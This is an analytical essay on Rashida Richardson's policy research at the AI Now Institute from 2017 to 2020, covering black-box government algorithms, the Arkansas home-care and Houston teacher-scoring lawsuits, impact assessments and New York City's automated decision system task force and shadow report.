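# Rashida Richardson and the AI Now Institute's policy recommendations, 2017–2020

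## Richardson's role at AI Now and her share in the annual reports

Rashida Richardson is a civil rights lawyer who ran policy research at the AI Now Institute from 2018 to 2020. The institute, a research center at New York University (NYU), studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. In those years it published annual reports, each with a numbered list of recommendations to governments, companies and researchers. It also published shorter papers on public agencies that use software to make decisions about people. Richardson signed many but not all of these documents, and her share in those she signed varies a lot.

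AI Now began as a symposium that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker co-chaired in July 2016, together with two offices of the Obama White House. AI Now Institute (2017) announced the institute's official launch for November 2017. The reports criticize large technology companies at length, and both women also worked for one, Crawford at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. The research agenda had four parts: bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labor and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure.

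Richardson came to AI Now from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, where she had been legislative counsel since January 2015. She lobbied, advised officials and drafted bills on subjects that included surveillance, education and criminal justice. She was already working on government algorithms there. The NYCLU's *Rashida Richardson* page lists her commentary "New York City Takes on Algorithmic Discrimination", dated December 12, 2017, four months before she changed jobs.

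Richardson's CV lists her AI Now job as running from April 2018 to October 2020, and an earlier version from about 2023 gives the same dates. Sources from July 2020 disagree about whether she had already left. Rutgers Law School (2020) welcomed her in a notice of July 16 as "formerly" AI Now's director of policy research. The next day *MIT Technology Review* cited her as the current director, in an article that AI Now included in its own news list. Her CV has the Rutgers visiting post starting in August 2020, so by her own account she held both positions for a while. Rutgers probably wrote its welcome with August in mind, though this is a guess. The discrepancy matters little here, since both annual reports that carry her name were out by the end of 2019.

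### Automated decision systems and black boxes

An automated decision system (ADS) is software or a data-driven process that makes decisions in a person's place or helps a person make them. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018), a guide for advocates, gives the example of a program that assigns students to schools based on their preferences. Richardson's CV lists the toolkit as joint work with Dillon Reisman.

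The toolkit defines an ADS broadly, to include the code and the people who collect the data, run the system and act on its output. The definition doesn't require anything most people would call AI, so an agency that automates a serious decision in an Excel spreadsheet might be operating an ADS. The toolkit concedes that the boundary will be difficult to draw, which makes the definition awkward to write into a law, where a clear boundary is needed.

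A black-box system is one whose workings are hidden from the people it affects, from outside reviewers, or sometimes from the agency using it. This happens for two quite different reasons.

One is technical opacity. If a programmer wrote the decision rules into a program, reading the source code may be enough to understand it. In machine learning, a program extracts patterns from past data, and the source code holds only the instructions for doing so. The patterns are stored in the model's "weights", the numbers that training adjusts. The AI Now Institute therefore told advocates that the training data or the model itself would usually be more helpful than the code.

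The other reason is legal secrecy. A vendor can refuse to let anyone inspect its system by claiming that it is a trade secret, however simple the program is.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system's method is too complex to reconstruct or merely secret. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Houston school district bought a system that scored teachers from their students' test results and used the scores in promotions and dismissals. No district employee could explain or reproduce the scores, even though the district had all the underlying data. For a teacher contesting a dismissal, the effect was the same whether the cause was complexity or secrecy. When the teachers sued, the vendor fought to keep its method secret. The judge ruled that using such a system on public employees could violate their right to due process (roughly, fair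 procedure before the government takes something away), and the district settled and agreed to stop using it.

Trade secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting a model require different remedies. A trade-secrecy waiver, in which a vendor agrees not to use such claims to block an audit, removes the legal obstacle but doesn't make a machine-learning model easier to interpret. Better methods for explaining models don't help if the vendor won't hand over the model.

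Richardson drew a slightly different distinction when she spoke for herself. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she called most of these technologies black boxes "both technologically and legally" (Richardson, 2019). By "technologically" she meant that they run on companies' own servers, where the public has no regular means of inspecting how they work. This objection is about access, so it could apply even to a program that is easy to understand. Both terms therefore concern who can inspect the technology, which I think fits a lawyer who had spent three years drafting legislation.

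### The annual reports, 2017 to 2019

AI Now released its second annual report, *AI Now 2017 Report*, on October 18, 2017, while Richardson was still at the NYCLU. Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford wrote it, and Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas edited it. The report made ten recommendations under four themes: labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. The first recommendation was that core public agencies stop using black-box systems. Richardson later worked on this problem, but she joined the institute about six months after the report appeared, and nothing connects her with the drafting of that recommendation.

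The report of December 2018 was the first of her tenure. Its theme was accountability, meaning who is responsible when an AI system harms someone and what the injured person can do about it. The ten recommendations range from stronger powers for existing regulators in fields such as health and education to a broader curriculum in university AI programs. The title page lists ten authors, including Richardson, and credits two more people with research assistance. The recommended citation on AI Now's website, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, adds an eleventh author, Amba Kak. Ten is probably the right number, since Richardson's CV lists the same nine co-authors as the title page.

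*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) followed on December 12, 2019. The 100-page report had sixteen authors, again including Richardson, and made twelve recommendations. The emphasis had moved from institutions toward the people opposing them, such as tenants fighting facial recognition in their buildings, and students and workers protesting technology companies' military and border contracts. Crawford and colleagues also tied the harms of AI to widening inequality.

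It is less clear whether the AI Now Institute published an annual report in 2020. Its news list for February to September of that year shows none, but the two previous reports both appeared in December. A December 2020 report would have come after Richardson left. The institute's major publication between February and September was *Regulating Biometrics*, a September 2020 collection on regulating technologies that identify people by their bodies. Richardson and Stefanie Coyle wrote its chapter on a community's response to face surveillance in schools.

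### What can be credited to her

None of the three reports assigns a recommendation to a person. Campolo and colleagues presented theirs as the views and research of the institute, and thanked the experts at a symposium and workshop for informing them. Whittaker and colleagues wrote "we". The order of names doesn't show who contributed what either, because the 2018 title page lists the two founders first and everyone else alphabetically. Richardson's listing as an author shows that she was part of the group that put its name to the recommendations, but not that she wrote, proposed or even much supported any particular one. It is weaker evidence of her role when she is one of sixteen authors than when she is one of ten.

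Her smaller projects are much better evidence. The strongest is *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), the outside review of New York City's task force on automated decisions, which names her as its sole editor. An editor doesn't necessarily write every chapter but is responsible for the whole. Her papers with one or two co-authors are the next strongest evidence. Besides the toolkit with Reisman, her CV lists two reports on lawsuits over government algorithms, *Litigating Algorithms* (2018 and 2019), with Jason Schultz and Vincent Southerland, and *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), a law review article on police data with Schultz and Crawford. That article lists Richardson first, out of alphabetical order, which usually indicates the lead author.

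Testimony and interviews in Richardson's own name are excellent evidence of what she was prepared to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what she originated. In her Senate testimony of June 25, 2019, for example, she made seven recommendations under the heading "AI Now's Policy Recommendations for Congress". Four of them correspond to items in the 2018 report: the waiver of trade secrecy, the use of truth-in-advertising law against AI vendors, protection for whistleblowers, and a full account of the data, components and labor behind a system. Several sentences are identical in the two documents. She may have been reusing her own drafting, or she may have borrowed the institute's agreed text, as a policy director reasonably would.

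The other three are more informative because they are not among the ten recommendations of 2018. Richardson asked Congress to make companies disclose, by name and vendor, the technologies involved in decisions about consumers. She also asked it to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical questions for Congress until 1995. Finally, she wanted companies to carry out and publish algorithmic impact assessments, which review a system's likely effects and risks, before releasing products to the public.

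Richardson's support for algorithmic impact assessments is also easily mistaken for authorship. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, set out the institute's framework in April 2018, the month Richardson started. She promoted the idea and argued for extending it from government to private companies, but her colleagues designed the original framework.

Richardson seems likely to have contributed to the 2018 report's long section on automated decisions in government, because its many court cases and complaints about trade secrecy are very close to what she was publishing that autumn. But the same reasoning would credit the section to Schultz, who co-wrote *Litigating Algorithms* with her, had already worked on the impact assessment framework, and also signed the annual report.

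In her current CV, Richardson writes that at AI Now she "designed and executed" a policy research agenda, "headed" multidisciplinary research teams and "spearheaded" an advocacy strategy. Her earlier CV describes her as designing, implementing and coordinating AI Now's policy research strategy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rashida Richardson*, a profile from her time at the institute, uses the same three verbs, as does the Rutgers notice. These sources appear to repeat one biography, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

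The publications support much of this description. In two and a half years she steadily produced legal and policy work, co-organized workshops on algorithm litigation in 2018 and 2019, and represented the institute before the Senate. The claim that she "headed" the teams is harder to verify, since most of the papers don't describe who directed whom. The description also applies specifically to policy research. Whittaker and colleagues described AI Now as founded and led by Crawford and Whittaker, and its reports covered many subjects, such as the makeup of university AI programs, that were not closely related to her own papers.

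Both versions of the CV list the 2018 annual report but not the 2019 one. The omission is a reason to be only somewhat more cautious about attributing the 2019 recommendations to her, because the CV is incomplete. Its selected presentations omit the Senate testimony, and its publications omit comments to Canada's privacy commissioner from March 2020 that the AI Now Institute credits to her. The timing is some evidence that she had little to do with the 2019 report, since the task force review she edited came out eight days earlier, on December 4, 2019, and must have taken up much of her autumn.

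## Ending the use of black-box systems in public agencies

The first recommendation in AI Now's 2017 report was that core public agencies "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems". Campolo and colleagues meant agencies in "high stakes" fields, such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education. The recommendation covered pre-trained models, AI licensed from outside vendors, and algorithms that agencies had built themselves.

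The recommendation was for a conditional ban. An agency could keep using a system only if, at a minimum, the public could audit, test and review it and it met accountability standards. The recommendation doesn't specify who would do the auditing, what standards a system would have to meet, or how long an agency would have to comply.

The AI Now Institute's post *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, published with the report, compared high-stakes AI to a new drug, which must go through trials before release and monitoring afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. But the institute also acknowledged that there were no established methods for measuring the effects of AI systems in particular social settings. Read strictly, it was asking agencies to pass tests that didn't exist yet, which would have kept them from using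 a great deal of software.

### The 2018 recommendations

Whittaker and colleagues made ten recommendations in 2018, none of which was that agencies stop using black-box systems. In the first, they asked governments to give existing regulators more power to "oversee, audit, and monitor" AI, each in its own field. They offered the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as models, and argued that a single national AI safety body would struggle to match such regulators' expertise in their fields. In the fourth, they asked vendors to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit of software sold to government. They said public buyers should demand this waiver before signing a contract.

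The AI Now 2018 Report still criticized black-box systems, calling accountability for government algorithms "impossible" when the systems are opaque. But its proposals would have let an unexamined system run until a regulator objected, whereas the 2017 rule required agencies to stop using it.

The position softened but became easier to act on, at least for the waiver, a contract clause that a city or state can insist on when it has the most bargaining power. Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on what goes wrong in practice, and the 2018 report relies heavily on lawsuits in Arkansas and Houston as evidence of that.

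### Arkansas: home care hours

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and spends most of her waking hours in a wheelchair. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse assessed her for a state disability program and allotted her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor arrived with new software, and her allotment fell to 32 hours. According to Whittaker and colleagues, she got no explanation or chance to contest the result.

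In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court noted that nurses had set the hours of care by professional judgment for about seventeen years. Under the new method, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), software used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers. The state had assigned each tier a number of weekly hours, ranging from 6 to 81, and nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

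By the plaintiffs' own account, the change had reduced hours for 47% of beneficiaries by May 2016 and increased them for 43%. They complained that the cuts fell hardest on the most severely disabled.

Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in two courts, on different grounds. The federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), was about the notices the state sent to people whose care it was cutting. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for the recipient on her notice claims under the Constitution's Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act. It ruled against her on the claim that the program lacked "ascertainable standards", roughly, rules definite enough to check a decision against. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the agency then revamped its notices.

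Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017 over how the agency had adopted the rule. The lead plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy, like Dobbs, and had the same cut. State law required public notice describing the proposed change. The agency had released a 242-page packet containing the new rule, but its official notice never mentioned RUGs. The agency had also written to recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven, because they were likely to win on the notice claim and were already going without food, bathing and treatment.

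In May 2018 the trial judge extended this protection to everyone in the program. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the ruling barred the agency from using RUGs to allocate hours until it had properly adopted the rule. The agency issued an emergency rule that let it keep using RUGs, and the judge held it in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A new permanent rule took effect that October, and the trial judge lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot.

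Whittaker and colleagues summarized these decisions as a ruling that the program was "erroneous and unconstitutional", which I think overstates the result. The federal plaintiff won a constitutional claim, but it was about notices. None of the decisions held that the formula was wrong or that a state may not use an algorithm to allocate care.

The best evidence of error came from the lawyers' investigation. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which summarizes a workshop for people bringing such cases, reports that a close examination of the code and its documentation during the lawsuit showed that the system misjudged the needs of patients with cerebral palsy or diabetes. The software also contained several coding errors. This edition names no authors, but it lists Richardson as moderator of the session on expert witnesses, where the coding errors came up.

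*Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) is more pessimistic than the previous year's edition about what winning in court achieves. It found that Arkansas had developed its replacement system without public transparency and had begun to call the algorithm "tiering logic". Nurses regained some discretion over hours, but about 30% of the people in the program became ineligible under the new assessment, even though neither their conditions nor the eligibility criteria had changed. The plaintiffs' lawyers add in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that many people lost their care immediately, before they could appeal.

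### Houston: teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district then divided the result by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) and rated anyone below −2 "well below" expectations. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

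The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. They argued that the scores were irrational, that the system was too vague to follow, that it denied teachers equal protection, and that nobody could challenge a score without the information behind it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected every claim except the last. The judge wrote that governments may use "blunt tools" even if they work only marginally well.

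The surviving claim was about procedural due process. A public school teacher facing dismissal has a right to know the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. SAS withheld its source code and methods from both the district and the teachers, and the district didn't audit the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Because the scores depended on one another, correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's scores, so a teacher would have needed the whole district's data to check her own.

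The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed. Like the controllers, the teachers had a right to test the evidence themselves.

This ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that the district would pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination. The American Federation of Teachers' announcement, *Federal Suit Settlement*, specifies that this promise holds for as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. The district had already told the court that it ended its SAS contract in 2016, so the settlement mattered mainly as a limit on future systems.

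That condition and the judge's reasoning are both very close to AI Now's 2017 demand. The judge wrote that where secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The company can keep its algorithm secret, but the agency can't base dismissals on it. The 2018 recommendation would instead have the company give up the secret so that the agency could keep using the system.

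Both cases are also evidence against relying on sector regulators. The Arkansas agency says that the federal Medicaid authorities approved its program on the understanding that it would adopt an "objective tool" for allocating hours. Richardson and colleagues recount that the federal Race to the Top program gave more grant money to states that adopted value-added models like Houston's. The agencies with the relevant expertise had encouraged the kind of system that was later challenged in court, and I doubt that more power to audit would have changed their view.

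A trade-secrecy waiver would have helped the Houston teachers a lot. It would have helped Dobbs less, because her immediate problem was that the state changed the method without properly telling anyone and then didn't explain the result. The 2018 version was more practical as a purchasing rule but weaker as protection for the people affected.

### Impact assessments, the toolkit and police data

The institute's answer to the Arkansas problem was its April 2018 framework for algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now's page for the paper compares to an environmental impact assessment. The aim is to decide where an automated decision system (ADS) is acceptable, or whether it is acceptable at all. Reisman and colleagues set out five stages:

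1. **Pre-acquisition review.** Before buying a system, the agency considers whether it counts as an ADS and what harm it might do.
2. **Initial disclosure.** The agency tells the public which systems it has or wants, and publishes its own assessment of them.
3. **Comment period.** Residents and outside experts raise questions and objections.
4. **Due process challenge.** People who think that the agency has ignored a serious problem can contest the assessment.
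5. **Renewal.** The agency repeats the assessment later, since both the system and its uses may change.

In Arkansas, the second stage would have required the state to announce the new method before using it, and the third might well have revealed the problem with cerebral palsy. But this depends on the quality of the disclosure. The agency left the key change out of the notice for a 242-page packet, so it could presumably have written an unhelpful impact assessment too.

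Where no agency had carried out an assessment, advocates could still use Richardson and Reisman's October 2018 toolkit, which recommended examining the training data as well as the source code.

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined thirteen jurisdictions that had used or developed crime-prediction software while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In Chicago, they found that data from such policing had gone directly into the city's system. A police department could therefore pass an audit of its code and still use data from its past misconduct to decide where to send officers.

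In June 2019 Richardson extended the argument from public agencies to private platforms, testifying to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on persuasive technology, meaning design that keeps people using a service. She asked for named disclosures and published impact assessments, which would have given outsiders something to inspect. Four months later John Thune, the subcommittee's chair, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. It would have made large platforms tell users when they ranked content using personal data, and offer a version that didn't. This was a much smaller demand than hers, since it would have given users a choice without letting anyone examine the system. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

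### Objections

A ban on black boxes arguably holds software to a higher standard than people. Nobody could inspect an Arkansas nurse's reasoning for choosing 56 hours of care, and another nurse might have chosen a different number. Whittaker and colleagues replied that individual assessors can also be biased, but that their case-by-case decisions affect far fewer people than one flawed system applied to a whole population.

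This reply is incomplete, because a good system also has a wide reach. Ritchie Eppink, who led a similar lawsuit in Idaho, told Richardson's 2019 workshop that automated decisions there had overcome human bias in some instances and reinforced it in others. The Houston ruling is a better answer. The judge applied to software the rule that already covered human accusers and drug laboratories, under which the person losing a job must be able to check the evidence. The objection still has some force against the 2017 text, which calls for *public* auditing and testing that human officials don't usually face.

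Vendors object that disclosure would destroy their trade secrets. Houston's school district made this argument in court for SAS. The judge agreed that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put the company out of business, but held that the district couldn't violate its employees' rights to protect the company's secrets. Idaho claimed trade secrecy even for a disability formula the state had built itself. After a court ordered disclosure, the formula turned out to be unconstitutionally arbitrary.

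Disclosure might also let people game a system, for instance by learning which answers get them more hours of care. I find this objection more persuasive for tax or fraud enforcement than for the cases here. A nurse can check whether someone is able to walk, and Houston wanted teachers to respond to their scores by teaching better, which is difficult if they can't see how the scores work. Where gaming is a serious risk, confidential access for independent auditors is a reasonable compromise, though it is less than the public review AI Now asked for.

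The objection that transparency doesn't produce accountability seems to me the most serious, and much of the evidence for it comes from Richardson's own work. In Washington, DC, public defenders obtained details of a tool for predicting violence by young offenders. They found that only two studies supported it, one of them an unpublished master's thesis, and a judge excluded the tool from their case. Other judges kept using it. In Oregon, lawyers discovered that the state had programmed a 30% cut in hours into its assessment tool. They got the hours restored, but the pressure to save money that had led to the cut remained.

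Richardson and colleagues concluded that advocates should judge a lawsuit by whether it changes the agency as well as the software. Richardson described the difficulty in MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*. According to her, officials who had lost in court and been ordered to repair their system were saying, "We don't know how to fix it".

Impact assessments face a similar objection. Andrew Selbst, who had co-edited AI Now's 2017 report, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the assessments rely on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so technology firms will inevitably have some discretion over the result. *Assembling Accountability*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, adds that the impacts an assessment measures may not capture the harms people suffer. For example, an assessment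 of the Arkansas software could have reported average hours per recipient and missed the people left in soiled clothes.

The institute's best defense is that it never proposed transparency alone. In 2017 it called for accountability standards as well as access, and its 2018 framework included a way to challenge the agency. But the value of a right to challenge depends on the body that hears the challenge. Arkansas argued that ordinary appeals were enough to correct any errors, but it failed to preserve people's care during those appeals, even though due process required it to.

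### Federal rules in 2026

The federal government has since adopted parts of this program for its own agencies. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget gave them until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, maintain human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

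The memorandum resembles the conditional ban AI Now proposed in 2017 more than its 2018 recommendations, but agencies do most of the checking themselves, whereas AI Now wanted the public to be able to check the systems. It also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the Arkansas Department of Human Services or Houston's schools.

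## The New York City task force and the shadow report

New York City came close to requiring disclosure from city agencies more than seven years before the federal memorandum. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill covering agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017), the bill would have required these agencies to publish the source code, run data submitted by members of the public and return the results.

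Richardson testified for the NYCLU on October 16, 2017, two days before AI Now published its recommendation against black-box systems. Her testimony supported the bill and described ways an algorithm can fail. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 mistakes into a public benefits system, which wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients and pregnant women. Training data can carry past discrimination into a system's results. Officials may also defer to a score they don't understand.

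Published source code might have exposed the Colorado mistakes, but it wouldn't have shown bias learned from data. This arguably made the testing requirement the more valuable half of the bill. Anyone could have submitted two nearly identical cases and compared the results without reading any code.

City officials replied that the bill wasn't feasible as written, would create security risks and might let people game the systems. The gaming objection is strongest against the testing requirement, since someone could keep submitting variations until one worked. Google and the trade group Tech:NYC also sent witnesses. According to the shadow report that Richardson later edited, most public comments supported the bill.

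The bill then shrank. One draft required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS the agencies used, with its purpose. The December 7 version had no disclosure requirements and only created a task force to study the subject and make recommendations. The Council passed it 47–0 four days later. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, which became Local Law 49. According to the clerk's certificate from the New York City Council (2018), he returned it unsigned on January 17, 2018.

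In NYCLU's *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency*, Richardson praised the weaker bill as the first in the country "to take such a broad view of the problem". The press release doesn't mention the lost disclosure requirements. The ACLU was also hopeful the day after the vote. But the law gave the task force no power to demand information from agencies and stated that nobody had to follow its recommendations.

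### Eighteen months of deliberation

In January 2018 a coalition that included Richardson wrote to Mayor Bill de Blasio about appointments to the task force. Cahn, Narayanan and colleagues recommended leaving out the police department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the medical examiner's office. De Blasio gave seats to the first two, but he also appointed several people the coalition had suggested, including AI Now's Meredith Whittaker. The city announced that the task force would recommend procedures for reviewing and assessing the city's algorithmic tools.

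The coalition wrote again in August 2018, this time to the Task Force, offering a definition of an ADS, recommendations on each part of the law and a list of more than 127 experts and organizations to consult. The chairs thanked the coalition's members but didn't follow up. In March 2019, the coalition sent a third letter, complaining about the lack of progress and public engagement.

The Council called the three chairs to a hearing on April 4, 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor had announced the Task Force. They admitted that the Task Force still hadn't agreed on a definition of an ADS or reviewed a single system used by the city. They also disclosed that the city didn't plan to list its systems, even for the Task Force.

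Richardson testified at this hearing for AI Now. The shadow report summarizes the public testimony without separating her points from those of other speakers. The speakers objected to the slow progress, the neglected letters and the futility of a task force that had no real examples to study. One of the Task Force's outside members told the Council that the city was reluctant to share information the group needed to do its job. Albert Fox Cahn and O'Sullivan also submitted a statement (Cahn and O'Sullivan 2019). Cahn had taken part in the Task Force during 2018 on behalf of CAIR-NY, a Muslim civil rights group.

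A week later AI Now published its own chart of systems known to be in use in the city. Richardson spoke again at a public forum on May 30, where Brooklyn tenants described their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. In its written follow-up, included in its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), the institute asked the Task Force for recommendations that agencies could act on immediately. For example, it argued that the Task Force could propose a better appeal process for school matching without waiting for a complete theory of automated decisions. A matching error had sent 144 students false rejections from a sought-after school, but families could appeal an assignment only on fixed grounds such as medical hardship.

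### The official report and the city's defense

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report on November 19. Its main proposal was a central office, which it called an "Organizational Structure", to write guidelines, advise agencies and collect information about their systems. Agencies would report on their highest-priority systems first and publish what the law allowed. The same day, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations.

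The chairs defended the report as the product of consensus among twenty volunteers with very different expertise. Some members had wanted more specific rules, while others thought too much detail would suggest more certainty than the group had. Members also disagreed about whether the central office should have enforcement powers. The report doesn't name the people on either side. The report also argued for phasing in the rules so that agencies wouldn't have to meet many untested requirements at once.

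This is a reasonable defense of caution but a weaker explanation of why the group knew so little. Members had also disagreed about whether to look at city systems, partly because of concerns about privacy, security and proprietary information. They eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Richardson and her contributors, who finished their review without assessing the official report, wrote that agencies had provided selective information about only one system. Information about the other three may have come late. Even four examples would be little evidence on which to base rules for a whole city government.

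The accounts of public engagement differ too. The Task Force counted six community sessions across the five boroughs and more than 400 recommendations from all sources. Richardson's group reported that the summer meetings never appeared on the Task Force's website, and that only the host library and a council member's Twitter account advertised the Queens meeting. The sessions could have taken place as described but reached few people.

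### Two sets of recommendations

The shadow report came out on December 4, 2019. It lists 26 contributors besides Richardson, from AI Now, civil liberties groups and elsewhere, without attributing individual recommendations. Whittaker endorsed it despite having served on the Task Force. The contributors' job was easier than the Task Force's in one respect, because they didn't need the police department's agreement.

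| Subject | Shadow report, edited by Richardson | Official report of the Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Broad definition, with a public archive of covered and excluded systems | No new definition; guidelines for ranking systems by priority |
| Public information | A list of systems with their purpose, technical details and appeal procedures | Reports on priority systems first, published where legally permissible |
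| Explanations | Within 20 days, or five business days for critical matters such as benefits | Guidelines for answering inquiries, with no deadline |
| Unequal impact | A standard suited to each system, with a four-fifths test as an example | A central office to develop assessment methods |
| Harmful systems | Stop using them or redesign them; a right to sue | Officials meet and develop an action plan |
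| Enforcement | A permanent, independent body | No agreement on enforcement powers |

Many of the official recommendations were to develop a recommendation later. For instance, Local Law 49 had called for a procedure for getting explanations, and the Task Force proposed that the new office write guidelines for one. The shadow report supplied much more of the missing detail, although some of it needed further work.

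### Would the definition cover a spreadsheet?

Local Law 49 defined an ADS as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used to make decisions or help make them. The Task Force objected that this could cover a spreadsheet in which an employee adds up a column and then acts on the total. Some members still preferred a broad definition, because a narrow one might leave out systems that deserved attention. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the law was meant to address and make the recommendations unworkable.

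The shadow report's definition is, if anything, broader. It covers any "software, system, or process" meant to replace or assist human decision-making. But it then describes tools that affect human welfare, and it lets agencies exclude systems or whole categories. The report gives the example of short-lived Excel formulas that don't inform significant policy determinations. An agency would have to publish each exclusion with a reason, and the public could challenge it.

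These exclusions leave out a spreadsheet for ordering office supplies but still cover one that sets someone's weekly hours of home care. They should, because the Arkansas formula would have been just as harmful in Excel. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the proposal as a whole, but it does identify a real burden, since an agency must find out what software it has before it can explain what it left out. Excluding whole categories would keep this work manageable.

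The Task Force probably also exaggerated the difficulty. Local Law 49 has a second definition, for an *agency* ADS, limited to decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". The questions assigned to the Task Force use this narrower term.

Ranking systems by priority is a sensible alternative, and the official criteria include the size and duration of a system's effects. But agencies would identify their own highest-priority systems. Residents could comment on the general guidelines but would have no clear way to contest a particular ranking.

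### Explanations, vendors and harm

The deadlines for explanations are the clearest improvement on the official report, but the required content is less impressive. An explanation would cover the system's purpose and overall function, how staff use it, how the agency measures its value, and how to appeal. Most of this is about the system in general, so someone in Tammy Dobbs's position might have received a good description of the Arkansas software within five business days and still not known why it gave her 32 hours. Local Law 49 had called for an explanation of the decision and its basis.

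The shadow report recommends that the city's contracts require vendors to document their systems, because agencies can't explain a system they don't understand. A vendor would describe the data it used to build and test the system, and hand over design documents, marketing claims, and records of bias and accuracy testing. Agencies would also refuse to indemnify vendors, that is, to cover their legal costs if the system caused harm. The report names SAS, the company behind Houston's teacher scores, as a vendor that demands indemnification. Its citation appears to be a license for a SAS graphics add-on for the Chrome browser, which is poor evidence about contracts for a scoring system.

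If a system caused harm or had a disproportionate effect on a protected group, an agency would have to stop using it immediately if a comparable manual process existed. If stopping would do more harm, the agency would have to announce a redesign and bring in people from the affected community within 90 days. This exception accounts for people who may depend on a flawed benefits system. But the recommendation doesn't set a minimum level of harm, and almost any large program makes some harmful mistakes. Read literally, it might require an agency to shut down a system over one wrongful denial, even if the system makes fewer errors than the staff it replaced.

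### The four-fifths test

The shadow report offers a numerical test for unequal impact that agencies could adapt. The usual version, from federal hiring guidelines, divides one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. A result below four-fifths (0.80) counts as a sign of discrimination.

If a system selects 50% of applicants from one group for a program and 35% from another, the ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70, so the system fails. Under the shadow report's proposal, the agency could keep using the system only if it explained publicly why the system was necessary for an important purpose and why no less discriminatory alternative would work.

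The report words the test more loosely, applying it when selection rates differ "by four-fifths or more", which literally means a gap of at least 80%. In the example, the second group's rate is only 30% lower, so the system would pass. It would fail only if that rate dropped to 10%. The contributors almost certainly meant the usual test, but an agency's lawyers could exploit the difference if the city copied this sentence into a rule.

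The result also depends on which outcome the agency counts. If a fraud detection system flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of the flagging rates is 0.50. The ratio of the unflagged shares, 90% and 95%, is about 0.95, which passes easily. The first calculation seems better here because the harm comes from being flagged, but the shadow report doesn't specify which to use.

### Advice to particular agencies and other governments

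The recommendations for individual agencies are often more useful because they concern identifiable decisions. In fiscal year 2018, the city's child welfare agency removed 1,854 children from their homes without prior court authorization, and courts did not approve at least 20% of these removals. Richardson and her contributors warned that such data could end up in a predictive system. They wanted court authorization for removals and a ban on using an ADS to investigate families who were not the subject of a complaint. They also wanted parents under investigation to be told the specific scores the system had produced, an individual explanation missing from the general recommendations.

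The report recommended that the city release data on which schools students chose and where the matching algorithm placed them. Enrollment figures alone can't show whether segregation comes from who applies or from who gets in. If releasing the data would compromise students' privacy, an independent party could analyze it and publish the results.

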